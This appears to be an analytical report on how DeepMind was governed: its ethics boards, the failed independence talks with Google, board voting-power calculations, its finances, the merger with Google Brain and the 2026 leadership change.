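The health panel was the most open of these bodies and probably the most useful, but it had no vote on the transfer that ended it. The contract may have given the ethics board real power over AGI, if Hodson's source was right, but the board's secrecy kept the public from knowing whether it was doing anything.

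Inexperience explains some of this. The panel wrote that it had no comparable models to follow and had to invent its own rules. Years later Schuett, in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, still found only limited work on how to set up such a board in practice. But inexperience doesn't explain why, in every case where we know how a body ended, the companies had kept the right to close it. They could easily have written in a fixed term of several years, or a rule that the health team couldn't change owners unless the panel's members agreed.

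The hospitals were in a stronger position than the reviewers. Under English law, a company normally needs the other party's consent to transfer its contractual duties to another company. A hospital could therefore refuse to let Google take over its Streams contract, but it would have risked losing an app that DeepMind was supplying essentially free for the first five years.

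## How would an independent DeepMind have been governed?

DeepMind's founders wanted outsiders to have a right of refusal over the laboratory itself, like the one hospitals had over their Streams contracts. Suleyman told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2023 that he had spent "a huge amount" of his ten years at DeepMind trying to make external oversight a core part of its governance. Google's short-lived advisory council was meant as a first step, he said, but its members had no legal power to block a technology, couldn't investigate beyond their scope, and depended on what the company showed them.

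The talks with Google, which DeepMind code-named Project Mario, produced three main designs. DeepMind could become an "Alphabet bet", a semi-independent company under Alphabet but outside Google's core business. It could become a public-interest company without shareholders. Or it could split, with its applied work joining Google and its AGI research becoming semi-independent.

The fullest account is Mallaby's chapter on the talks, first published in the magazine Colossus. The Wall Street Journal had reported part of the story in May 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises that report and mentions a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* quotes the newspaper as saying that the managers wanted an independent structure for "the sensitive research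 they do". The nonprofit form is therefore well supported, but the board seats and fundraising figures depend mostly on Mallaby. Neither company has published a draft. Company law and DeepMind's accounts show how each design would have had to work, but not which terms the two sides had settled.

### The Alphabet bet and its nine directors

Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* (2017) already counted DeepMind's losses among those of "Other Bets", Alphabet's label for its ventures outside Google. The main change would have been a nine-seat board, known as the 3-3-3 board, with three seats each for DeepMind, Alphabet and outsiders.

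DeepMind and Alphabet would presumably each have chosen three directors. Deciding who chooses the three outsiders is harder. If Alphabet chose them, it would have picked six of the nine directors and could expect to win any vote. If the two sides had to agree on each name, either could leave a seat empty by rejecting every candidate. The outsiders could also choose their own successors, which would protect them from both companies but make them accountable to nobody.

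Shareholders could have removed directors from even a well-chosen board. A company's constitution can limit that power by giving some shareholders extra votes on a proposal to remove a director, and the House of Lords accepted such a clause in *Bushell v Faith* in 1970. But this only works if the company has more than one shareholder. If Alphabet had kept every share in the bet, it could have dismissed the three outsiders for voting against it, unless it had signed a separate contract promising not to.

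The other terms would probably have changed little. As an Alphabet bet, DeepMind could have owned its intellectual property, but Alphabet would still have owned DeepMind. Alphabet would have funded it, and Google would have supplied its computers. The board would have voted on disputes, and if Alphabet lost a vote, it could have used its powers as shareholder or cut DeepMind's next budget.

### How much power each side would have had

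If each group of three directors votes as a bloc and a proposal needs five of the nine votes, no bloc can pass anything alone, but any two can. In the Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, the blocs join the "yes" side one at a time, and the bloc that turns a losing side into a winning one casts the deciding vote. A bloc's power is the share of all possible orders in which it casts that vote. Three blocs can join in six orders.

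| Order of joining | Deciding bloc, on votes alone | Deciding bloc, if Alphabet also has a veto |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, Alphabet, outsiders | Alphabet | Alphabet |
| DeepMind, outsiders, Alphabet | Outsiders | Alphabet |
| Alphabet, DeepMind, outsiders | DeepMind | DeepMind |
| Alphabet, outsiders, DeepMind | Outsiders | Outsiders |
| Outsiders, DeepMind, Alphabet | DeepMind | Alphabet |
| Outsiders, Alphabet, DeepMind | Alphabet | Alphabet |

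If only votes count, each bloc decides in two of the six orders and so has one third of the power. Now suppose the seats stay the same, but Alphabet can also block any proposal by refusing to fund it. When DeepMind and the outsiders join first, they have six votes but still need Alphabet's money, so Alphabet decides. Alphabet now decides in four orders and the other two blocs in one each. Its share of the power doubles to two thirds, and theirs falls to one sixth each.

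The calculation assumes that nobody abstains and that all six orders are equally likely. It also leaves out the directors' preferences. DeepMind's three directors might often have sided with Alphabet, which employed them and had paid some of them in stock. The outsiders would then have lost the vote, regardless of how many orders they decided in the calculation.

Bloc voting is a strong assumption too. UK directors must exercise independent judgement, whoever nominated them, and three outsiders with different backgrounds would surely have disagreed at times. If the outsiders vote separately while the companies' blocs hold together, the index gives DeepMind and Alphabet 30% each and each outsider about 13%. The outsiders' combined share is then 40%, more than they have as a bloc. Alphabet and DeepMind each need to persuade only two of them. With the budget veto added, Alphabet's share is 65%.

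The most doubtful assumption is that Alphabet's money matters to every decision. Training a large model is expensive, so Alphabet could have blocked a proposal to train one by vetoing the budget. But refusing to release a model or to sell it to an army needs no new budget. The first column is more accurate for those votes, and DeepMind and the outsiders could have outvoted Alphabet. The 3-3-3 board would therefore have been better at stopping things than at starting them, which is roughly the purpose of a safety board. Alphabet could still have punished a refusal in the next year's budget, and the index doesn't account for such threats.

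### The global interest company

The founders coined the term "global interest company", which isn't a category in UK law. The name resembles "community interest company", a UK form of company that must by law use its assets for the community and is supervised by a regulator. The legal form the founders had in mind was a company limited by guarantee, which British charities and other nonprofits commonly use.

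Such a company has members instead of shareholders. Each member promises to pay a fixed sum, often £1, if the company fails. The members elect and remove the directors, normally with one vote each, but own nothing they could sell. This form alone wouldn't have made DeepMind independent, because if Alphabet had been the only member, it would have had the same control as it has through DeepMind's single share. For DeepMind to be independent, other members would have needed more than half the votes to choose the directors, or more than a quarter to stop Alphabet from rewriting the constitution. The constitution could also have required a particular outsider's consent to certain changes, though the members could still have removed that rule if they all agreed.

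The directors' duty would have changed as well. When a company's purposes go beyond benefiting its members, UK law requires its directors to pursue those purposes. A director who turned down a profitable contract because it was dangerous would have been much safer legally than a director of an ordinary subsidiary. But the public could not have sued a director who accepted the contract. Normally only the company or its members could have sued, so this protection also depended on who the members were.

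UK law has no procedure for converting a company with shares into one limited by guarantee, so the founders would have needed a new company. Google would have had to transfer DeepMind's share or its business to that company. Companies House would then have stopped listing an Alphabet company as having the right to appoint or remove a majority of DeepMind's directors.

Ownership of the intellectual property would have mattered more in this design than in the Alphabet bet, because the two companies would have been fully separate. If the laboratory had owned the technology and licensed it to Google, it could have restricted the licence to certain uses and sued for infringement if Google went beyond them. Courts readily order infringers to stop, so this would have been a much better way to enforce a ban on military use than the promises of 2014. If Google had kept the property and licensed it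 to the laboratory, Google would have set the limits. As a compromise, the laboratory could have owned its inventions but given Google an exclusive licence to use them commercially. Google would then have kept most of the commercial value, and the laboratory could not have earned commercial income from anyone else.

Without shares, the global interest company could not have sold stakes to investors, so it would have relied on fees, gifts and loans. It also could not have paid staff in its own stock. DeepMind's 2022 accounts include stock-based compensation among its staff costs, so researchers who moved from Alphabet to the new company would have wanted cash instead, or would have had to care enough about the mission to accept less.

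Google would almost certainly have remained DeepMind's supplier of computers. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s mounting losses show why it’s hard to run an AI research* (2021), DeepMind ran mainly on Google's cloud services and TPU chips, probably at a discount. It could have rented other chips elsewhere, but it would have had to adapt its software and pay full price. A supply contract with Google would have needed a long term, a price formula and a guaranteed place in the queue when Google's own products needed the same chips. Members would have voted to settle disputes among themselves, but disputes with Google would have gone to court or private arbitration, and neither a court nor an arbitrator could have forced Google to renew the contract when it expired.

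### The 2017 split

Under the 2017 plan, DeepMind's applied teams, the part of the company Google could use most quickly, would have joined Google, while the AGI researchers would have worked in a semi-independent organisation. This may be the partial spin-out that The Wall Street Journal reported.

"Semi-independent" leaves open the most important term, which is who would have appointed most of the research company's directors. If Alphabet had, the split would have been little more than a reorganisation. Outsiders would have had real power if Alphabet had appointed only a minority, but over a smaller organisation than in the other designs. Google would have owned the applied products outright. The research company might have owned its new inventions, but it would have had to license many of them to Google, since Google had no other reason to pay for them.

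The split would also have taken away DeepMind's income. DeepMind's turnover in 2017 was £54.4 million, which a spokeswoman said mostly reflected work for Google, such as cooling its data centres and improving Google Assistant, according to Business Insider India's *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions* (2018). That kind of work would have moved to Google. The research company would have kept many of the expensive researchers and the computing bills, with almost nothing to sell. Its AGI researchers would have been formally freer than before but financially weaker, because they would have depended on a grant, and the funder could have attached conditions to it or stopped paying.

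Deciding what counted as applied work would have caused the most disputes. A program that improves a voice assistant can use the same methods as research on general intelligence, and a successful AGI project would eventually become a product. Google would have had a strong incentive to call a valuable system applied, and the researchers to call it AGI. The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement had the same weakness because it depended on a definition of AGI. A neutral panel could have classified each system, but it would have needed to see unfinished research and decide before Google built a product on that research.

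The transfer of the Streams team to Google was a small split of this kind, and City A.M. reports that the hospital contracts moved too. Streams was fairly easy to separate because it used no machine learning, but a general-purpose model cannot be separated as cleanly.

### Who would have paid?

Mallaby reports that the founders planned to collect $5 billion in pledges from outside backers, and that Reid Hoffman, who had attended the ethics board's meeting at SpaceX, pledged $1 billion. Some later summaries instead describe Hoffman's money as an exit clause that Google had agreed to. His promise to fund the founders if they left made a threat to resign more believable, but it didn't give them a legal right to take DeepMind's technology with them, which only Google could grant.

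The UK accounts show how much of DeepMind's costs the money would have covered. This report includes the 2021 figures because funding under a 2017 plan would have had to cover that year too.

| Year | DeepMind's costs | DeepMind's turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £164m | £40m |
| 2017 | £334m | £54m |
| 2018 | £568m | £103m |
| 2019 | £717m | £266m |
| 2020 | £780m | £826m |
| 2021 | £1,254m | £1,365m |

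At $1.30 to the pound, $5 billion is about £3.85 billion. If the laboratory had started drawing on that money in January 2018 and had no other income, it would have run out around the middle of 2022. Hoffman's $1 billion would have lasted about fifteen months. At 2017 costs, the $5 billion would have lasted more than eleven years, but costs grew quickly. A backer who lost interest or money could also have failed to honour a pledge, leaving a funding gap in the middle of a long project.

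DeepMind's finances would have looked much better if Google had stayed on as a customer. DeepMind lost about £947 million ($1.2 billion) across 2018 and 2019, then reported a £44 million profit for 2020. The $5 billion would have covered those losses several times over. But the profit came from turnover tripling in a single year while costs rose by only 9%. TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021) took this as a sign that DeepMind was now inextricably tied to Google's products and business model. The turnover came from other Alphabet companies, so Alphabet had a lot of influence over whether DeepMind made a profit. An independent DeepMind with Google as its only large customer would have faced a budget veto over its board's decisions, just as it would have as an Alphabet bet.

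DeepMind's costs might also have been higher outside Alphabet. Staff were the largest expense, at £398 million in 2018, or 70% of the total. City A.M. cites an estimate of about £478,000 per employee, including pensions and travel. Computing looks cheaper in the accounts, but DeepMind bought it from within Alphabet, and an outside supplier might have charged far more. According to Quartz, DeepMind paid a "management service fee" of £41.1 million in 2016 for things like property and running its computer systems.

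The terms of any separation would also have had to deal with DeepMind's debt, because Google would have had less reason to waive a large loan to a departing company than to a subsidiary. The £883 million loan that BNN Bloomberg found in the 2018 accounts was larger than Hoffman's pledge at the same exchange rate.

Mallaby also describes a trading team of about 20 people at DeepMind. Trading profits could in principle have paid for research without any donor or customer. The team would have cost about £6 million a year, based on DeepMind's 2017 average of roughly £290,000 per employee (£200 million in staff costs for about 700 people). But to cover all of DeepMind's costs in 2020, each member of the team would have had to earn £39 million.

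Traders also need capital. At an annual return of 20%, which would be excellent for a large fund, earning £780 million would require £3.9 billion, or about $5 billion. That is the total the founders hoped to raise in pledges, and they could not have both invested the money and spent it on research. Some fast trading strategies earn far higher returns, but usually only on much smaller sums. As long as Alphabet owned DeepMind, it would also have owned the traders' profits.

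## Why did Google refuse, and how did the talks end?

Larry Page at first supported more independence for DeepMind, according to Mallaby's chapter, the main source for the dates in 2016 and 2017. By the summer of 2016 the two sides had a term sheet, a short outline of a deal written before the contracts. The idea of independence went back to the creation of Alphabet in 2015, which allowed ventures such as the driverless car company Waymo to become separate companies. DeepMind's founders heard that they could do the same, according to Parmy Olson, who broke the story of the talks in The Wall Street Journal and discussed it on the podcast Keen On America in November 2024.

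In November 2016 David Drummond, Alphabet's chief legal officer, raised "concerns". Sundar Pichai, who ran Google but not yet Alphabet, objected that AI was central to Google's Search and Cloud businesses. Waymo could leave Google without changing how Search worked, but Pichai did not think DeepMind could.

Page was senior to both men and could probably have overruled them. He and Sergey Brin, Google's other founder, together held more than half of Alphabet's votes. Page was an ally of DeepMind's founders, but he left the details to executives who disagreed with him. The Less Wrong *Book review* concludes from Mallaby's account that Google's founders understood the future of AI better than Pichai but weren't active enough in the company to offset his focus on the nearer term.

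DeepMind's founders acted as if the deal were close. In June 2017 they took their staff to Aviemore, in the Scottish Highlands, and told them that DeepMind would become a separate organisation, although the deal was still unsigned. A red-lined document, a draft with one side's deletions and changes marked on it, arrived ten days later. The founders may have hoped the announcement would put pressure on Google, since backing out would now disappoint the researchers it most wanted to keep. But they also risked losing their own credibility if Google didn't sign.

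Olson found that Google had signed a term sheet promising DeepMind $15 billion over ten years. She gives no date, so this may be the 2016 document or a later one. A signed term sheet usually doesn't oblige either side to complete the deal, and the founders seem to have treated theirs as more final than it was.

### How the talks ended

According to Olson, DeepMind removed Suleyman from his management post in 2019 after an outside lawyer investigated allegations of bullying. He went on leave and then became a vice president at Google in California. His departure left the talks without the founder who had pushed hardest for outside oversight. In December 2019 Page stepped down, and Pichai, who had objected to the plan, took charge of Alphabet as well as Google. Olson thinks Hassabis lost his link to the top of the company as Page withdrew.

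It's not clear how much negotiating went on after that. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which summarises Mallaby's book, says that lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let DeepMind go. Counted from the 2016 term sheet, that would end in 2019. Olson places the decisive reversal later, during the Covid pandemic, when Google's executives told Hassabis that they would not let DeepMind spin out and would integrate it more closely. She assumes that Pichai made the decision but says she doesn't know. Both accounts could be right if the serious work stopped in 2019 and nobody told the staff for another year or more.

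Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that the talks had ended. (In the podcast Olson is unsure whether the year was 2020 or 2021, but in her newspaper report of 21 May 2021 she dates the announcement to late the previous month.) He also said that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses, according to the extracts on Slashdot. Olson says the vast majority of the staff were very disappointed. They had spent almost four years expecting what Hassabis had announced in Scotland.

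DeepMind replied publicly three days after the newspaper report, in an update to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021). A spokesperson said that the company had "of course" explored "different structures within the Alphabet group" to support its long-term research, and that it was proud to have "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

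The spokesperson didn't deny that the founders had asked for independence or that Google had refused, but described the talks more narrowly than the newspaper did. An Alphabet bet is part of the Alphabet group, while a nonprofit company that Alphabet did not control would have been outside it. "Operational autonomy" probably meant that DeepMind's managers ran its daily work, which they could do under almost any owner. The founders had wanted a right to refuse the owner, and the spokesperson didn't claim that they had one.

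### Google's reasons

According to Olson's sources, Google told DeepMind that a nonprofit structure made no sense given how much money Google had put in. DeepMind's costs came to about £2.6 billion from 2016 to 2020, and Alphabet paid nearly all of it, either as fees for research or by covering losses. Adding the purchase price brings the total to roughly $4 billion by the end of 2020, excluding the smaller costs of 2014 and 2015.

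But this explanation doesn't fit the timing. Drummond and Pichai objected in 2016 and 2017, when Google had spent far less. Hodson calls even the 2017 loss of £282 million "a pittance" for Alphabet, although he adds that its chief financial officer, Ruth Porat, had taken an interest in other subsidiaries that lost money. And if Olson is right about the term sheet, Google had been willing to promise an independent DeepMind $15 billion, nearly four times what it had spent by 2020, which would be unusual for a company that objected to the cost.

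A stronger financial argument for refusing is that ownership gave Google a claim on whatever the research would earn. Giving up that claim for nothing could have led other Alphabet shareholders to sue. A chief legal officer would have had to consider that risk, and it may have been one of Drummond's concerns, though that is speculation. The money Google had already spent was gone whether it kept DeepMind or not, so on this argument it matters mainly as a sign of how valuable Google expected the research to become, which is close to what Pichai was saying.

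Pichai's objection explains more of the refusal. DeepMind earned little from Alphabet in 2016, so he must have been thinking about later products rather than what it already did for Google. Its billings to Alphabet companies then grew about twentyfold by 2020, so Google had more to lose by letting it go as the talks went on. That would explain why Google moved from a term sheet to changes and then to a refusal.

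The value of DeepMind's technology explains Google's refusal only if Google also doubted that an exclusive licence would give it what it needed. With such a licence, Google could have let the company go and kept the commercial value of its work. Google also didn't depend on DeepMind to improve Search. Google Brain published the Transformer in June 2017, the same month as the meeting in Aviemore.

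Google had reason to doubt that an exclusive licence would be enough, because the founders wanted independence partly so that somebody could refuse to let Google use the technology in certain ways. The licence would keep competitors out, but it wouldn't help Google if the technology's owner decided that a model was too dangerous to hand over. Olson reports that the founders were approaching people like Al Gore and Barack Obama to sit on the new board. Google would have found it embarrassing to quarrel in public with a former president, and very hard to use his pay as leverage. I think Google most likely refused because a board that took safety seriously would have been a major risk to Search and Cloud.

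But Pichai's objection is known largely through Hassabis, whose side lost. Pichai may have had other reasons that he didn't give DeepMind, such as wanting one AI strategy instead of two.

### Why the founders couldn't easily walk out

Google may also have refused because it doubted that the founders would leave. That would explain why refusing seemed safe, though not why Google wanted to keep DeepMind. The evidence is mostly indirect. In 2019, Hodson thought Hassabis was unlikely to leave. He found that three AI engineers had left since the start of that year, which he considered a small number but notable because departures were rare. A prominent security engineer had also left for Google.

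The founders had a weak legal position from the day of the sale because they were no longer directors of DeepMind. According to Companies House's *People for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman left the board on 24 January 2014. From June 2016 until the talks ended, the company's two directors were Kenneth Yi, an attorney whose address was Google's headquarters in California, and Ronan Harris, whose address was an office in Dublin.

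On 24 October 2019, DeepMind Technologies issued 5.25 billion new shares for £525 million, according to CompTrack. Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* shows that four days later the company filed a solvency statement and a new statement of capital, which UK companies file to reduce their share capital. The transfer of intellectual property to another Alphabet company followed on 31 October.

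A UK company with large accumulated losses normally can't give assets to its owner. The share issue, the capital reduction and the waiver of DeepMind's £1.1 billion loan that year probably cleared the losses so the transfer would be lawful. The filings don't link these steps to Project Mario. They could have been preparation for a separation, since a company without debts is easier to spin out. But the founders had no vote on any of them, and by November the UK company no longer held some of the property an independent DeepMind would have needed.

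Resigning would not have given the founders the technology either. Under UK law, an employer owns the inventions that employees make in the course of their normal duties, and the copyright in code they write as part of their job. Hodson's source said that the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement stopped Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, which could have given the founders an argument in court over AGI. But nobody has reported that the agreement gave them the right to take that property to a new company. They would also have had to replace Google's computers.

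The founders could still have left. Researchers take their knowledge with them, and AI laboratories publish many of their methods. OpenAI began in 2015 without Google's patents or chips, and the Less Wrong reviewer cites OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that an independent laboratory could raise enough money, though with difficulty. The founders' real leverage over Google was the threat of starting a new laboratory with their best people.

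To carry out that threat, they would have had to persuade hundreds of people to move at about the same time. A researcher who left alone would give up colleagues, computing power and perhaps unvested stock for a company that might never get going, so everyone had a reason to wait for others to commit first. The founders couldn't openly organise the move, because senior employees owe their employer a duty of loyalty, and English courts have sometimes issued orders against people who recruited a team for a rival while still employed. A new employer would also have had to offer very high pay, since many of DeepMind's researchers earned £1 million a year or more, according to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*.

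Reid Hoffman's pledge of $1 billion was meant to solve part of this problem, but it covered less of DeepMind's costs every year. It would have paid for more than four and a half years of work at 2016 costs, but just under one year at 2020 costs. Google gained from the delay, even if nobody there planned it. As long as independence seemed to be coming, employees who cared about it had a reason to stay, and by the time Google refused, leaving had become much more expensive.

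### From legal structure to personal influence

According to Mallaby, Hassabis later came to think that trying to negotiate a "trustless structure" had damaged trust between DeepMind and Google. "Trustless" is a cryptocurrency term for a system that works even if its users don't trust each other. Hassabis turned instead to personal influence. He planned to stay close to the people who ran Google and try to be present when they made decisions about AI.

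The kind of contract the founders wanted has to cover everything the owner might do wrong, such as selling to an army or cutting the budget to punish a vote. Negotiating such clauses for years gives each side many reasons to suspect the other. The founders were also raising money from outsiders so that they could leave, which probably worried Google's executives.

Hassabis had been let down by outsiders too. Mallaby, quoted in the Less Wrong review, writes that Hassabis was angry after OpenAI's founding because Musk and Hoffman had listened to DeepMind's plans at the SpaceX meeting and then used them "to double-cross him". He and Suleyman still went to Hoffman later for the $1 billion, but the experience could well have made Hassabis doubt that independent board members would be any more trustworthy than Google.

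The loss of trust is less convincing, though, as an explanation of why the talks failed. Drummond raised his concerns within months of the term sheet, too early for drawn-out negotiations to have soured the relationship. Pichai's objection was about Search and Cloud, so Google would have had the same commercial reason to refuse a founder it trusted completely.

Hassabis also had strong reasons to defend the outcome, because he still worked for Pichai when Mallaby interviewed him. He relied on personal influence, and telling a biographer that he still wished he had a contract would have reduced it. He would probably have said much the same whether he was content or resigned, so his words are better evidence of the strategy he chose than of whether it was right.

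Hassabis could point to real benefits from staying. According to Axios, Google's cash let DeepMind's scientists do long-term research without worrying much about revenue, while OpenAI was testing advertisements and projecting a loss of $14 billion for 2026. Asked at Davos whether he felt pressure to make money in such ways, Hassabis said he felt no "immediate pressure" to make "knee-jerk decisions". But these are benefits of having a rich owner, which the founders had never objected to. Under the term sheet Olson describes, an independent DeepMind would also have had Google's money.

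Hassabis's personal influence grew for a while. Olson said in 2024 that former DeepMind and Google executives had told her he could become Google's next chief executive. Less than two years later, he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

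## How did the merger with Google Brain change who decides what is trained?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about a year and a half after Hassabis told his staff that the independence talks had ended. Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red", as Nolan recounts. OpenAI was much smaller than Google, and its chatbot used the Transformer, which Google researchers had invented.

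Google then had two laboratories that could build large models, DeepMind and Google Brain. Hassabis later told Fortune's editor-in-chief that Google did not have enough computing power for two "frontier projects", which are attempts to build one of the most capable general-purpose models of their time (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*).

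His explanation is credible, but he gave it almost three years after the merger. In April 2023 he and Pichai told staff that merging would speed up progress, and Pichai mentioned Google's computers as a strength. Both accounts can be true, because a company trying to catch up would be unlikely to advertise a shortage. The shortage would also have been a problem for the founders' old plan, since by 2023 Google would have had to choose between supplying computing power to an independent DeepMind and training a frontier model of its own.

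### One laboratory from two

Pichai announced the merger on 20 April 2023 in a note to employees. The company published the note with a short introduction as *Google DeepMind*, credited to Pichai and Hassabis. Hassabis, who had run one of Google's two main AI laboratories, became chief executive of the combined unit and took charge of developing Google's "most capable and responsible general AI systems".

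Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became Google's chief scientist. Pichai called this an "elevated role", but *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) cites two anonymous sources who said Dean was leaving management and would no longer oversee large teams. He kept a great deal of technical influence, as Pichai asked him to head the most critical AI projects. The first was a series of models for several kinds of data, such as text and images, which became Gemini.

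From the day of the merger, Dean, a technical leader of the laboratory's most important training project, reported directly to Pichai, Google's chief executive, and not to Hassabis. Pichai didn't specify in his note whom Hassabis reported to.

The rest of Google Research stayed outside the new unit, under James Manyika, a senior vice president, and kept its work on algorithms, privacy, quantum computing, health, climate and responsible AI. Some of its teams also built models, so for another year Hassabis did not control all of Google's model training.

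Hassabis wrote in his own note to staff, *Announcing Google DeepMind*, that the unit needed "to simplify the way we make decisions". He also announced a Scientific Board to oversee the direction of research, led by Koray Kavukcuoglu, an early DeepMind researcher. Kavukcuoglu, Dean, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Zoubin Ghahramani, who came from Google Brain, would help Hassabis choose the board's members from "across the orgs".

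The Scientific Board had a broader scope than the ethics board of 2014 because it covered all of the laboratory's research, not only AGI. But its members were colleagues, and Hassabis's note mentions no outsiders and no power to overrule management. The 3-3-3 board that the founders had wanted would have included three outsiders with votes. The Scientific Board could not protect the laboratory from its owner, though it could help it choose between research projects.

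### Out of the Other Bets

Alphabet changed how it accounted for DeepMind before it announced the merger. When it reported its results for the last quarter of 2022, it told investors that DeepMind would leave "Other Bets", its group of side ventures. From the first quarter of 2023, it would count DeepMind's costs among the corporate costs that it doesn't charge to any business segment. Alphabet's *An update on certain reporting and disclosure topics in our Q1 2023* (2023) attributes the change to DeepMind's "increasing collaboration" with Google's consumer services, its cloud business and the remaining Other Bets. Alphabet put the merged unit in the same category from the second quarter.

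The announcement came in February, more than two months before the merger. Alphabet had evidently decided by then that DeepMind was no longer a side venture, whether or not it had also decided to merge it with Google Brain.

The change also made DeepMind's costs harder to see. Alphabet (2023) recalculated its earlier results to match, and the 2022 operating loss of Other Bets shrank from $6.1 billion to $4.6 billion. Much of the difference was probably DeepMind, but investors can't work out what DeepMind cost from these figures because Alphabet changed how it divided other costs at the same time. That moved some corporate costs to Google's consumer business, so the unallocated corporate costs for 2022 fell from $2.7 billion to $1.3 billion, even though they now included DeepMind's.

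Alphabet's accounting categories show who pays for AI training, though they don't determine what is trained. *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas* lists the development of Alphabet's general AI models, including the researchers' pay and the computers they use, under "Alphabet-level activities". No single product division pays for Gemini's training, so none can stop it by withholding money. The budget is therefore left to the people who run the whole group, the most senior of whom is Pichai.

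In 2023 DeepMind lost the label, which it had held for years without getting the board its founders wanted to go with it.

### More teams, less distance

In April 2024 Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that he was moving the remaining model-building teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind. He wrote that this would concentrate "compute-intensive model building in one place" and give Google's product divisions a single point of access to the models. He also moved Google Research's responsible AI teams there. Google Research kept computing systems, basic machine learning and applied science.

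The merger strengthened Hassabis's position, since any Google team that wanted a large model now had to come to his laboratory. But as the only supplier to every product division, including Search, YouTube and the cloud business, the laboratory couldn't easily set their requests aside to work on something else for two years.

The Gemini app team followed in October 2024, moving to Google DeepMind under Hassabis from Knowledge & Information, the division that includes Search and advertising. In *The AI opportunity*, Pichai (2024) expected the move to get new models into the app faster, improve feedback and make "post-training" more efficient. In post-training, developers adjust the behaviour of a model that has already learned from its main body of data, partly by using people's judgements of its answers. The team that tracked what users liked therefore now worked more closely with the developers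 who made these adjustments.

Google also transferred the teams behind AI Studio and the Gemini API, which outside programmers use to build on the models, according to Digital Watch's *AI teams merged into Google’s DeepMind for faster progress*. By then Google DeepMind served consumers and developers as well as Google's own divisions. In 2023, Alba and Love wrote that people inside the company associated the old DeepMind with ideas that might never be used directly in Google's products.

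| | DeepMind in 2022 | Google DeepMind in 2024 | Google DeepMind after August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Hassabis, chief executive | Hassabis, chief executive | Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president |
| Where the head works | London | London | Mountain View, California |
| Place in Alphabet's accounts | Other Bets | Corporate costs | Corporate costs |
| Google's other large-model teams | Outside, mainly in Google Brain | Inside from April | Inside |
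| Gemini app | Did not exist | Inside from October | Inside |

Most of these changes gave the laboratory more to do. In late 2024, Hassabis had more staff and more influence over Google's products than he ever had before the merger. He would also have found it harder to take the laboratory out of Google, because it now contained large parts of the company. A spin-off would have removed the model from Search and the team from the Gemini app.

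Hassabis had spent years trying to put a board between his research and Google's products, but he defended the result of the merger. He told Fortune that the laboratory was the "engine room" of Google, and that the company was recovering the "shipping culture" of ten to fifteen years earlier by taking "calculated risks" and moving fast. He added that Google was still careful about what it released.

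In June 2025 Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu, then the laboratory's chief technology officer, the new post of Google's chief AI architect. Kavukcuoglu also became a senior vice president reporting directly to Pichai, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*. His task was to build Gemini into products across the company, and he moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View.

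Kavukcuoglu remained Hassabis's deputy at Google DeepMind but now also answered to Pichai. If Hassabis and Pichai had disagreed about a model, he could have taken instructions from either of them. According to four people cited in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), he became the central figure in deciding Gemini's direction over the following months, while some of the laboratory's other leaders lost influence.

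### The change of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, while continuing to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory. He oversees the development of Gemini, frontier AI research, the Gemini app and the developer teams, according to memos by Pichai and Hassabis published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have final say on major decisions.

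A chair normally leads a board of directors, but neither memo mentions a board. Pichai wrote that Hassabis would be "advising across models and research", and Hassabis wrote that he would work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters". Hassabis therefore no longer has the authority to stop the training of a particular model, though he can still argue against it, and Pichai will probably listen.

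This is close to the role Hassabis chose when he gave up on a legal structure and decided to rely on personal influence. He has access to the person who runs Google, but his influence used to come partly from running the laboratory, and an adviser without a large staff has less bargaining power.

Kavukcuoglu had worked at DeepMind for thirteen years, started its deep learning team and helped create DQN, the program that learned to play Atari games. Hassabis wrote that he had "total confidence" in Kavukcuoglu. Because Google appointed a long-serving DeepMind researcher, it is hard to describe the change in August 2026 as a simple takeover by product managers.

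Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reports that some employees saw the change from a chief executive to a senior vice president as a loss of standing. Legally, the two positions are much the same, because Pichai could have replaced the holder of either. But staff and outsiders can more easily see a chief executive as the head of a separate organisation, which makes removing one harder.

At a meeting on 6 August, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several nontechnical teams would leave Google DeepMind and report to corporate Google, according to two of Cai's sources. Cai doesn't identify the teams. The leaders also said that day-to-day work would stay the same, which may have been true for most researchers. But the change would make it harder for the laboratory to operate alone, because it would depend on Google for support staff.

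### Did Hassabis choose to go?

Hassabis wrote that he had decided "now is the right time" to hand over daily operations, and Pichai wrote that the two had long discussed such a role. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) supports their accounts. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking said that nobody forced him out. He had found little satisfaction in being a technology executive and was more interested in science and in preventing AI catastrophes.

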